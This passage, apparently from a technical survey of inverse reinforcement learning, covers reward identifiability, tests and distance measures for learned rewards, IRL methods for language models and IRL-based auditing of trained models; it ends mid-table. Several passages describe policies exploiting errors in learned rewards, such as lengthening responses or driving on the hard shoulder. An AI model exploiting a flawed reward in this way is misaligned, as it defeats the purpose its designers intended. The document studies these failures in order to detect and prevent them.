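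Sixteen people also tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built one house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero made a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. It had treated the correction as evidence about the goal, in line with Jeon and colleagues' formula.

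Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and the user's task as the hidden goal. Rewarding the assistant for completing the task over a whole conversation would encourage it to ask what the user meant. The method would need a realistic prior over what users want. The Minecraft experiments had one because the training and test houses came from the same collection.

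## Checking a learned reward before using it

A learned reward can predict every recorded action and still recommend the wrong one after a small change in the environment. Before testing the reward, it therefore helps to work out what the data could have determined about it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does this for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of data and the right demonstrator model. The paper lists the changes to a reward that would leave the data unchanged. No amount of that data can distinguish two rewards that differ only by such a change. This is harmless if both rewards lead to the same behaviour wherever the system will be used.

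### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Three kinds of change matter most:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as in the park-gate example. Here Φ must be zero wherever the task ends.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action and keeps the average the same. If an action leads to two places equally often, the learner can add 3 to the reward for one and take 3 off the other. It can also assign any reward at all to results that never happen.

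Shaping has no effect on choices because its terms cancel along any path from a starting state s₀ to the end of the task:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

Each Φ(s) except the first is added once and subtracted once, so every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

| Change to the reward | Optimal behaviour | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour |
|---|---|---|
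| Scaling | Same | Different, if β stays fixed |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same |
| Redistribution | Same | Same |
| Making an inferior action worse | Same | Different |

For the two noisy models, Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same. Far more changes leave optimal behaviour the same, because it reveals only which actions are best. If a driver never takes a short gap, that gives no evidence about whether the penalty for taking one is 1 point or 100. A noisier driver occasionally takes one, which does give evidence about the size of the penalty.

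If a person's errors in comparing pieces of behaviour follow the Boltzmann formula, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, because how often the person prefers one piece shows how much better it is. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only the order of the pieces. When outcomes are random, that order may not be enough to find the best policy, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't show whether B beats an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

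Cao and colleagues show how much freedom remains under maximum causal entropy. With n states and k actions, the learner has nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. The learner can pick any value v(s) for each state and then compute a reward that fits perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

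In a simulated task with 10 states and 5 actions, a learner received the exact dynamics and the demonstrator's exact policy. The learned rewards reproduced that policy with errors of around 0.0001, but they were not the true rewards.

Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the system only has to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Much of narrow value learning meets this condition, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes.

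### A rewired button

Suppose a learner watches a robot in a hall with a button and a lever. The button leads to room A and the lever to room B, and the robot always presses the button. The robot's goal may be to press the button or to reach room A. An electrician then swaps the wires, so that the button leads to room B and the lever to room A.

| Candidate reward | Original wiring (button, lever) | Best act | Swapped wiring (button, lever) | Best act |
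|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing the button | 1, 0 | Button | 1, 0 | Button |
| 1 for being in room A | 1, 0 | Button | 0, 1 | Lever |

The two rewards differ only for pressing the button and landing in room B, or pulling the lever and landing in room A. Neither happens with the original wiring, so no number of extra recordings from that hall would distinguish the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result about the states and actions where the new dynamics differ from the old. For any expected rewards you choose there, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives exactly those values in the new environment. Suppose the button originally leads to room A 90% of the time and to room B otherwise. A reward of 1 for reaching room A makes pressing the button worth 0.9 on average. A reward of −99 for reaching room A by the button and 900 for reaching room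 B by it also makes pressing worth 0.9. If the button now leads to room A only 89% of the time, pressing is worth 0.89 under the first reward and 10.89 under the second.

The data don't rule out −99 and 900, so a sensible learner would avoid them only because of its built-in preferences. Redistribution is impossible if the reward is not allowed to depend on where an action leads. The two rewards in the table are still possible under that restriction, because the learner can attach one to pressing the button and the other to being in room A a moment later. In a narrow domain, a designer may know that people don't care about buttons. Otherwise, someone has to watch what the robot does after the rewiring.

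### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Observing the same preferences under different conditions narrows the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can determine the reward up to an added constant if both demonstrators follow the maximum-causal-entropy model with the same reward, but their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. In the researchers' simulated task, adding a policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to the original one with 0.95 reduced the learner's errors in recovering the true reward to about a tenth of their previous size.

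The park gate example shows why a second discount factor helps. The altered reward moves 1 point from before the gate to after it, a change that can't be detected from the routes of walkers who don't discount. A walker with a discount factor of 0.5 counts the later point as half a point, so the altered reward makes routes through the gate worth 0.5 less and lowers their odds by a factor of about 1.6. If this walker uses the gate as often as the unaltered reward predicts, the altered reward must be wrong.

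However, nobody can set a person's discount factor, and Skalse and Abate's misspecification theorems show that a wrong guess about it distorts the learned reward. Changing the layout is usually more practical.

Two environments can also differ in ways that don't help identify the reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same altered reward. In the earlier chessboard example, the walker must always move to a neighbouring square, which hides any bonus for white squares. If the walker moves like a knight in the second environment, the colour still changes at every step, so the bonus stays hidden.

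A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. A person with one step left considers only the immediate reward, while someone with ten steps left also considers later rewards, so comparing their behaviour separates the two. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed end and distinguish two degrees of success. In the weaker, the learner recovers the person's preferences between whole paths from the same start, and in the stronger, it recovers the reward of every state and action up to a constant. They prove that the weaker degree is always achievable from maximum-entropy behaviour when the start is fixed and actions have deterministic outcomes. The stronger degree also requires enough variety in the possible paths. According to Cao and colleagues, it is achievable if the person can wait at the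 starting point, can reach every state within d steps, and has a known deadline at least d + 1 steps away.

### Letting the learner choose the tasks

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate reward ambiguity that never affects behaviour, which they regard as superficial, from ambiguity that better experiments could remove. If the learner can choose the environments itself, their algorithm removes the second kind with surprisingly few of them, a number proportional to log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε.

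*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a part θ that stays the same in every task and a known part R for the task at hand. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers the courtesy of not blocking in neighbouring cars.

When the learner sets the tasks, it can find θ by repeated halving. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 everywhere, and the learner wants to know how much someone minds standing on a lawn. It lets them either stay there or leave for a reference place worth zero:

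1. Without pay they leave, so the lawn is worth at most 0.
2. For 0.5 per step they still leave, so it is worth at most −0.5.
3. For 0.75 they stay, so it is worth at least −0.75.
4. An offer of 0.625 halves the remaining range again, and its midpoint is then within 0.0625 of the truth.

The learner can include every other place in the same four tasks, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of places. But the method assumes that people respond perfectly to small differences in pay.

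In the more realistic version, the learner doesn't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person steps in only if that policy would lose more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of values of θ that might be right, and acts as though the centre were correct. When the person steps in and demonstrates a better policy, the learner cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, keeps the half that favours the person's policy, and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around that half. With d unknown numbers in θ, each correction shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))), and a small region around the truth always survives. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

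2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For 10 unknowns and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm will make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). If the person shows single paths instead of complete policies, the bound grows roughly with d²/ε².

The learner may never identify θ this way. If the same task keeps coming back, copying the first demonstration is enough, and the learner can do that without learning anything more about θ. The person also has to notice every mistake, and the bound counts all mistakes equally, however much damage they do. A thousand badly made coffees might be tolerable, but the thousand bad merges would have to happen in a simulator.

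### Held-out behaviour and fresh policies

The easiest test is to predict demonstrations that the learner hasn't seen. It can expose missing features, overfitting and a poor demonstrator model if the held-out recordings differ enough from the rest. The tester should compare predicted frequencies with real ones as well as count correct guesses. A reward that predicts a short gap 12% of the time is wrong if drivers take one 40% of the time, even though "no short gap" is the best single guess in both cases. The test can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour, so it would have passed every wrong reward in Cao and colleagues' simulation.

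The next step is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Many methods train a reward and a policy together, so the reward may be accurate only in the states that policy visited. A new policy starts from random behaviour and may reach states where the reward is wrong. Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot failed in most trials when they reused a fixed reward for a new cup position. Training several policies with different random starts is worthwhile, because one may find an error that another misses.

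People should judge a policy optimised for a learned reward by measurements that the reward doesn't include, such as collisions or harsh braking. The policy will usually score a little higher on the reward than the demonstrators do, since they make mistakes. If it scores much higher by doing something nobody demonstrated, someone should watch its behaviour before trusting the score.

### Probing chosen situations

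A tester can also construct situations where the right answer is obvious and see how the reward scores them. The tester should compare complete paths that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the shaping terms then cancel. Shaping can make the reward of a single state misleading.

For the reward that penalised driving fast with the wipers on, two such comparisons are enough to expose the mistake. The tester compares the scores of a fast drive and a slow one on a dry road, first with the wipers off and then with them on. The fast drive scores higher with the wipers off but wrongly scores lower with them on. But someone has to think of the wipers first, so probing works best for mistakes that people can imagine.

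### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can measure how far the learned reward is from it. The numerical difference between the two is a poor measure. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way, or be arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite order. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 for two options give the same ranking as 1,000 and 0, but rewards of 0.001 and 0 give the opposite ranking to 0 and 0.001.

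Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a better measure in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first adjusts each reward so that any shaping disappears. It then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which also removes differences of scale. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

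The EPIC distance between two rewards runs from 0 if they are equivalent to 1 if they are opposite. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising one reward when the other is true, even if the dynamics change. The limit is looser when the distribution of transitions used to compute the distance gives little weight to the transitions that the policies use.

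EPIC does not account for redistribution, so it can give a large distance between rewards that are equivalent in a particular environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse and others published in 2023, takes the environment's dynamics into account. It removes both shaping and redistribution, scales the results to a common size and then measures the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward can lose only a little under the true reward, and a large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a lot.

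In the button example, if all four combinations of control and room count equally, the correlation between "press the button" and "be in room A" is zero, so the EPIC distance is 0.71. The STARC distance is zero with the original wiring and takes its largest possible value after the swap. The STARC distance is therefore exact for one environment but has to be recomputed for the next. The EPIC distance is more cautious and doesn't depend on the wiring.

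Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward to compare with the learned one. A team can still learn a reward from each half of the data and measure the distance between the two. A large distance is a warning, but a small one shows only that the method is consistent, since both halves may contain the same misleading correlation.

### Trials in a changed environment

The last test before use is to change the environment, train or plan again with the frozen reward, and see whether people approve of the result. Fu and colleagues did this when they moved the wall and disabled the ant. The most useful changes break a link that held throughout the demonstrations, as swapping the wires does. If people also demonstrate the task in the changed environment, the learner gains the second environment that the identifiability theorems require.

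A run of successful trials is weaker evidence than it seems. If a car completes 300 trial merges without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a car with that rate would get through 300 merges without failing about 5% of the time. The trials also provide no evidence about changes that nobody tested.

### Low error and high regret

A reward can be accurate on nearly all its data and still produce terrible behaviour when a system optimises it. Suppose drivers in a queue have three options, and the true reward runs from −9 to 1:

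| Response to the queue | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in lane | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Merge late | 29.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Use the hard shoulder | 0.1% | −9 | 2 |

The learned reward is wrong by 11 points in one case in a thousand, so its average error is 0.011, about 0.1% of the reward's range. But a car that maximises this reward always uses the hard shoulder, which gives it a regret of 10, the worst possible. The average error is small because it weights each error by how often the demonstrators took that action, and they rarely used the hard shoulder.

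Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove two general results about this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. One is that, if the data cover every possibility, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. For the hard shoulder to score at least as high as waiting, the learned reward's errors on those two options must add up to at least 10 points. Those errors raise the average least if they all fall on the hard shoulder, where they add 0.01, so any reward with an average error below 0.01 avoids this mistake.

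However small a learned reward's error, the reward can still lead to high regret on some data distributions. This can happen whenever a bad policy keeps to situations that are rare enough in the data. If only one recorded driver in a million used the hard shoulder, the safe level of error would fall from 0.01 to 0.00001, and if none did, no level would be safe.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the new policy close to the behaviour in the data. Suppose the penalty makes the car choose each option with probability proportional to its share of the data times exp(learned reward / λ). With λ = 1, the car uses the hard shoulder 0.3% of the time, but with a weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, it does so 97% of the time. The stronger penalty also fails if the learned reward for the shoulder is 11 instead of 2. That change raises the average error only to 0.02, but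 the car then uses the shoulder 96% of the time.

Checking the reward is even harder in IRL, because nobody can measure the reward's error directly, only how well the reward predicts behaviour. The most direct remedy is to collect new data from the optimised policy. If that policy always drives the car on the hard shoulder, one person watching a single trip will notice the mistake, and the learner can include that judgement in the next fit. The policy has to run in a simulator or under supervision, and each new policy may exploit a different error.

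### Inferring values from other values

All these tests check a learned reward against things that people have done or can judge. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their behaviour could ever reveal. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which nearly everyone values.

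His proposal is to let a system make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome o is its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact is the expected value of xᵢ if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't, according to the person's own beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she believes that it cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 8%, that having flu is 50 points worse than not having it, and that the injection itself is 1 point worse than no injection. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 50 − 1 = 5 points to her. If she learned that she was already immune to flu, it would be worth −1.

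De Font-Reaulx thinks an IRL system might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It then could not infer that she wants to avoid flu, and presumably would still book her an appointment after the vaccine stopped working. This is the button problem again, with the vaccine as the button and health as room A. It also resembles Wei Dai's worry about a system that has learned only that people want dollars.

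The criticism applies to some uses of IRL more than others. IRL already distinguishes the reward of a state from the value of what follows it. If the model of the task includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it, a reward for staying healthy can explain Miriam's choice. The standard methods give no reason to prefer that explanation to the one that she likes vaccines, but de Font-Reaulx's structure could provide one as a prior. He says that the world models used in reinforcement learning offer the basic tools for it.

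His paper gives a formula and examples but no experiment, and the inference requires knowing a lot about the person. Miriam, for example, may have had the vaccine only because her employer required it. He also doesn't say what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is harmless.

He agrees that the problem grows as a system can affect more. A music service only needs to predict which songs people will like, and statistics from other listeners do that well. A designer in a similarly limited domain can often skip the general theory and ask what each rewarded outcome is for. For example, if vaccination is rewarded because it prevents flu, the tests should include a case where it doesn't.

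### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the first ones to check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor predictions even in familiar conditions | Missing feature, or the wrong model of what people noticed and could do | Ask demonstrators what they were responding to; add it and refit |
| Good predictions on a random test set, poor ones at a new junction | A feature that only accompanies the real one | Record cases where the two come apart |
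| Near-certainty about a reward that predicts the wrong frequencies | The true reward is not among the candidates | Widen the set of candidates; infer β along with the reward |
| Odd rewards for single states, but sensible rankings of whole paths | Potential shaping | Leave it alone in the same environment; test again after any change |
| Two rewards fit equally well but disagree after a change | Shaping or redistribution | Collect demonstrations under the changed dynamics |
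| A fresh policy does much worse than the one trained alongside the reward | The reward is accurate only near the original policy's behaviour | Keep refitting the reward on the new policy's behaviour, or keep the old policy and discard the reward |
| A very high learned score for behaviour nobody demonstrated | An error in a rare situation | Have people judge that behaviour; add their judgements and retrain |
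| The system repeats a mistake that most demonstrators make | A shared bias or false belief | Give people the facts, or tasks with known goals, and see what changes |
| The system refuses harmless actions | Too few tasks gave anyone a reason to take them | Add tasks that require those actions |
| The system pursues a means that no longer serves its purpose | The learner rewarded the means itself | Add the purpose to the state description; record cases where the means fails |

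## Inverse reinforcement learning with language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To apply IRL, researchers treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and example responses as the demonstrations. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are known and deterministic, and researchers don't need to estimate them or build a simulator. Because the transitions involve no chance, researchers can also use the path-level maximum-entropy model without attributing lucky outcomes to the demonstrator's choices.

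Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to language models because there are so many possible texts. Zeng and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10^102 different 20-token responses. Different texts also never lead to the same state, because each state is the whole text so far. The proof that AIRL can separate a reward from shaping requires a chain of links between every pair of states. In text, two states are linked only if they are identical except for the last token, so the proof doesn't apply.

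Several methods therefore treat the whole response as a single action. This removes any shaping between tokens, but a score for the whole response doesn't show which part was good.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token, which makes it a form of behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it also solves an IRL problem. A language model gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the Boltzmann formula at β = 1. If Q(s, a) is the logit of token a after text s, and V(s) is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, this is the policy rule from soft value iteration, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). IQ-Learn's reward is then r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text with a added. If we add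 up these rewards over a response and set V to zero at the end, nearly all the V terms cancel:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Without discounting or a penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the left side, averaged over the demonstrations, while fine-tuning maximises the right side. An ordinary fine-tuned model therefore already implies a reward for every token.

However, fine-tuning doesn't determine that reward uniquely. Adding 3 to every logit for the second token of a response leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves 3 points of reward from the first token to the second. This is the same kind of change as moving a point of reward from before the park gate to after it. Li and colleagues avoid choosing between such rewards by using log π(a | s) itself, which differs from r only by shaping.

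Recovering this reward is not useful by itself, because maximising log π plus an entropy bonus gives π again, and maximising log π alone gives a policy that always writes the most probable response. An explicit reward is useful for scoring text the model wrote, choosing among candidate responses, or training on prompts for which nobody has written a response. A person can also inspect the reward if it is simple enough.

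### Training a reward and a policy together

Zeng and colleagues fit a reward to demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator gives response y to prompt x with probability

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is a default policy, such as the model before fine-tuning, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means that the demonstrator stays closer to the default. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations then means finding the reward that maximises

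E_demo[r(x, y)] − β E[log Z(x)]

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But β log Z(x) is also the best score any policy can get if it earns r and loses β times its KL divergence from π₀. Substituting this gives a joint objective for the reward and the policy:

max_r min_π E_demo[r] − E_π[r] + β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The learner can estimate this by sampling from the policy. Training then alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, as in guided cost learning, with sampled responses in place of robot movements.

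Suppose a support assistant initially replies politely half the time, while the demonstrations are polite 90% of the time. Training raises the reward for politeness because polite replies are more common in the demonstrations than in the assistant's samples. With β = 1, the policy reaches 90% when the reward for polite replies is 2.2 points higher than for curt ones. The samples then match the demonstrations in average politeness and training stops, but the learned reward remains higher for polite replies.

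If the reward can be any function, this procedure produces the same policy as fine-tuning. Any policy π fits the formula above with r = β log(π/π₀), so searching over all rewards is the same as searching over all policies. To improve on fine-tuning, a method has to restrict the reward, use extra prompts, or change the objective.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, mention two forerunners from 2024. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier and colleagues studied IRL as an alternative to fine-tuning by maximum likelihood. *Inverse-RLignment* trained a classifier to distinguish a fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's, then used it to pick the best of several responses. The paper used the fine-tuned model's responses instead of the demonstrations to reduce the risk that the classifier would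 learn who wrote a text rather than what made it good. It left repeatedly training the classifier and policy to future work.

### Rewarding what fine-tuning changed

The formula r = β log(π/π₀) gives a reward without any further training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, fine-tune a model on demonstrations and reward each response by

log π_SFT(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. The reward is positive for responses that fine-tuning made more likely. PPO then trains the fine-tuned model further on this reward, and it can use prompts that have no example responses.

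Suppose the original model gives a careful answer half the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 60%. If PPO reached its optimum, the model would give the careful answer 77% of the time with a penalty of 0.5 for departing from the fine-tuned model, and 92% of the time with a penalty of 0.2. The method pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it, so it would also strengthen any bad habits in the demonstrations.

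Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TULU-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 examples, and then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Fine-tuned model | After Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| Maths problems (GSM8k) | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| Graduate-level questions, with reasoning (GPQA) | 23.9 | 24.3 |
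| Conversation, adjusted for length (AlpacaEval) | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Conversation, unadjusted (AlpacaEval) | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Extending fine-tuning from two passes over the data to six lowered the average score from 30.0 to 24.2, so more of the same training would not have produced these gains. But scores on maths and graduate-level questions hardly improved. The conversation scores come from an automatic judge, and the much larger gain in the score unadjusted for length suggests that longer responses account for part of that gain.

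Other results were also mixed. Llama 3 8B's score for following instructions rose from 28.4 to 41.5, but its score for graduate-level questions with reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3. When Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 responses to the fine-tuning data, PPO improved both models' maths scores, but their length-adjusted conversation scores fell slightly. They also found that the reward generalised less well when the original model was weak or the demonstrations were poor.

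Li and colleagues reward each token separately. They compare the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Log probabilities are never positive, so without the subtraction, each extra token usually lowers the total and the policy learns to stop early. In one example, the researchers changed a correct calculation of a worker's overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens, which shows that it can locate an error, at least in this example.

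The experiments used pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model learned from the same 100,000 examples, and the reinforcement learning stage used no new prompts. GPT-4o chose the resulting policies over the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and test. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Without the halfway copy, the win rates were 40% to 51%.

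Li and colleagues also tried giving the same total reward at the end of each response. Rewarding each token did better by 11 to 14 percentage points with Mistral, but only by 0.6 to 5.8 points with the other models. Zhang and colleagues had tried a token-level version of their own reward and found that it caused problems with response length. They used the original model for comparison instead of a halfway copy, which might explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

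The two theoretical guarantees in *Beyond Imitation* are less reassuring than the experiments. One bounds the reward's error by the policy's error, provided that training includes a strongly curved penalty on the reward, but the result linking fine-tuning to IQ-Learn uses no such penalty. The bound's proof also assumes that the best policy matches the demonstrations exactly. Under that assumption, the "correct" reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the demonstrations contain.

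The other guarantee is that a gain of m in the learned reward raises the true reward by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error on any token. For a 500-token response and an ε of 0.01, the learned reward must rise by more than 10 points to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues restrict the reward instead. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration. Training alternates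 between updating the policy and refitting the classifier on the policy's recent responses.

The researchers wanted one model to answer adults and children differently. They generated 4,000 demonstrations by giving GPT-5.1 separate instructions for each audience, then trained a separate reward for each. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained model to the original. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and the percentages exclude pairs where its choice depended on the order.

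| Training | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. In this test, the demonstrations served as the better responses and the original Qwen model's responses as the worse ones.

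With Qwen, PARED after fine-tuning did best for both audiences, raising the win rate from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. With Gemma, it improved on fine-tuning only for children, and averaging two of PARED's features did much better than the learned reward. A reward learned from demonstrations is therefore not always better than a simple one written by hand.

PARED seems more useful when demonstrations are scarce. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, fine-tuned Qwen had a win rate of 57.9%, compared with 64.6% for PARED starting from the original model and 65.5% for PARED after fine-tuning. The reward was less useful for choosing among finished responses. Given 16 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, the candidate it scored highest beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. The figure for adults was 54.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

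It is also unclear how much the separate rewards contribute to adapting to each audience. On new responses, the two classifiers together scored a random demonstration higher than a random response from GPT-OSS-20B 87.5% of the time. A single classifier that wasn't given information about the audience did so 87.3% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the ordinary responses, the figure was only 67.6%. Much of what the classifiers detect may therefore be differences between the models' styles rather than the instructed behaviour.

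Because the features have names, a person can see some problems in the learned weights. When the researchers stopped refitting the classifier, they found that it scored longer responses higher, although interactions with other features also mattered. The fine-tuned Qwen policy exploited this, and its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. With regular refitting, responses averaged about 648 tokens at the end of training.

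Refitting raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8% in that case. When the researchers removed length from the features, the win rate was 83.7% without refitting and 84.6% with it. A designer who suspects one feature can therefore get nearly the same benefit by removing it, but refitting can also help with features that nobody suspected.

The judge rated Qwen's responses higher after PARED fine-tuning, although they matched the demonstrations less closely. A measure of the distance between the responses and the demonstrations on the eight features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during training. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths, and that models, not people, wrote all the demonstrations.

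### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reward models trained on comparisons also infer a reward from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises

log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options. A demonstration is instead a choice from all the responses the person could have written.

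Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to tell a professor that an assignment will be late. In the demonstration, the student apologises, explains the delay and promises a new date. A comparison also includes a reply in which the student says they were busy and professors have to deal with it. Someone has read this rude reply and rejected it, so a reward that scores it above the polite one contradicts their judgement. With only the demonstration, the learner has to assume that the writer considered and rejected such a reply.

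Many methods that learn from demonstrations, including LEOPARD, create their own comparisons by treating the model's responses as worse than the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues criticise one of these methods, SPIN, because this assumption isn't always true. People can prefer a model's response to a demonstration, even if they couldn't have written that response themselves.

The learned reward also depends on which model supplied the rejected responses. Wiliński and colleagues note that, if the scoring function is flexible enough, the best-fitting reward ranks responses by how much more likely the demonstrator is than that model to write them. Suppose a good demonstrator apologises in 80% of replies and the model in 90%. The best-fitting reward then favours replies without an apology, even if the demonstrator approves of apologies.

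Learning from comparisons still requires assumptions about people, who may choose the more confident or longer answer without checking it. But comparisons provide direct evidence about specific bad responses, which demonstrations often lack. A learner can use both, as LEOPARD did in the control tasks described earlier.

### Auditing a trained model

An auditor can also apply IRL to a trained model, treating it as the demonstrator and trying to estimate from its responses what its training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text.

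They paired each trained model's response with the original model's response to the same prompt, then fitted a reward that scored the trained model's response higher. The reward was a linear function of the original model's internal representation of a text. It classified texts as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one.

Both figures were slightly better than the accuracy of the reward the researchers had used in training. That would be useful for a toxicity filter, but it is a problem for an audit, because if the original reward wrongly penalised harmless texts, an auditor would want the recovered reward to do the same. The researchers had also paired toxic responses with non-toxic ones, so they already knew what difference the method should find.

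*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. It uses a bell-shaped prior over the weights and applies the comparison formula above, treating the trained model's response as better than the original model's. It updates the posterior over five batches of data. The demonstrators were models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained with a toxicity classifier or a helpfulness model as the reward.

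| Result for the recovered reward | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: trained model's response scored higher | 75.2% | 77.3% |
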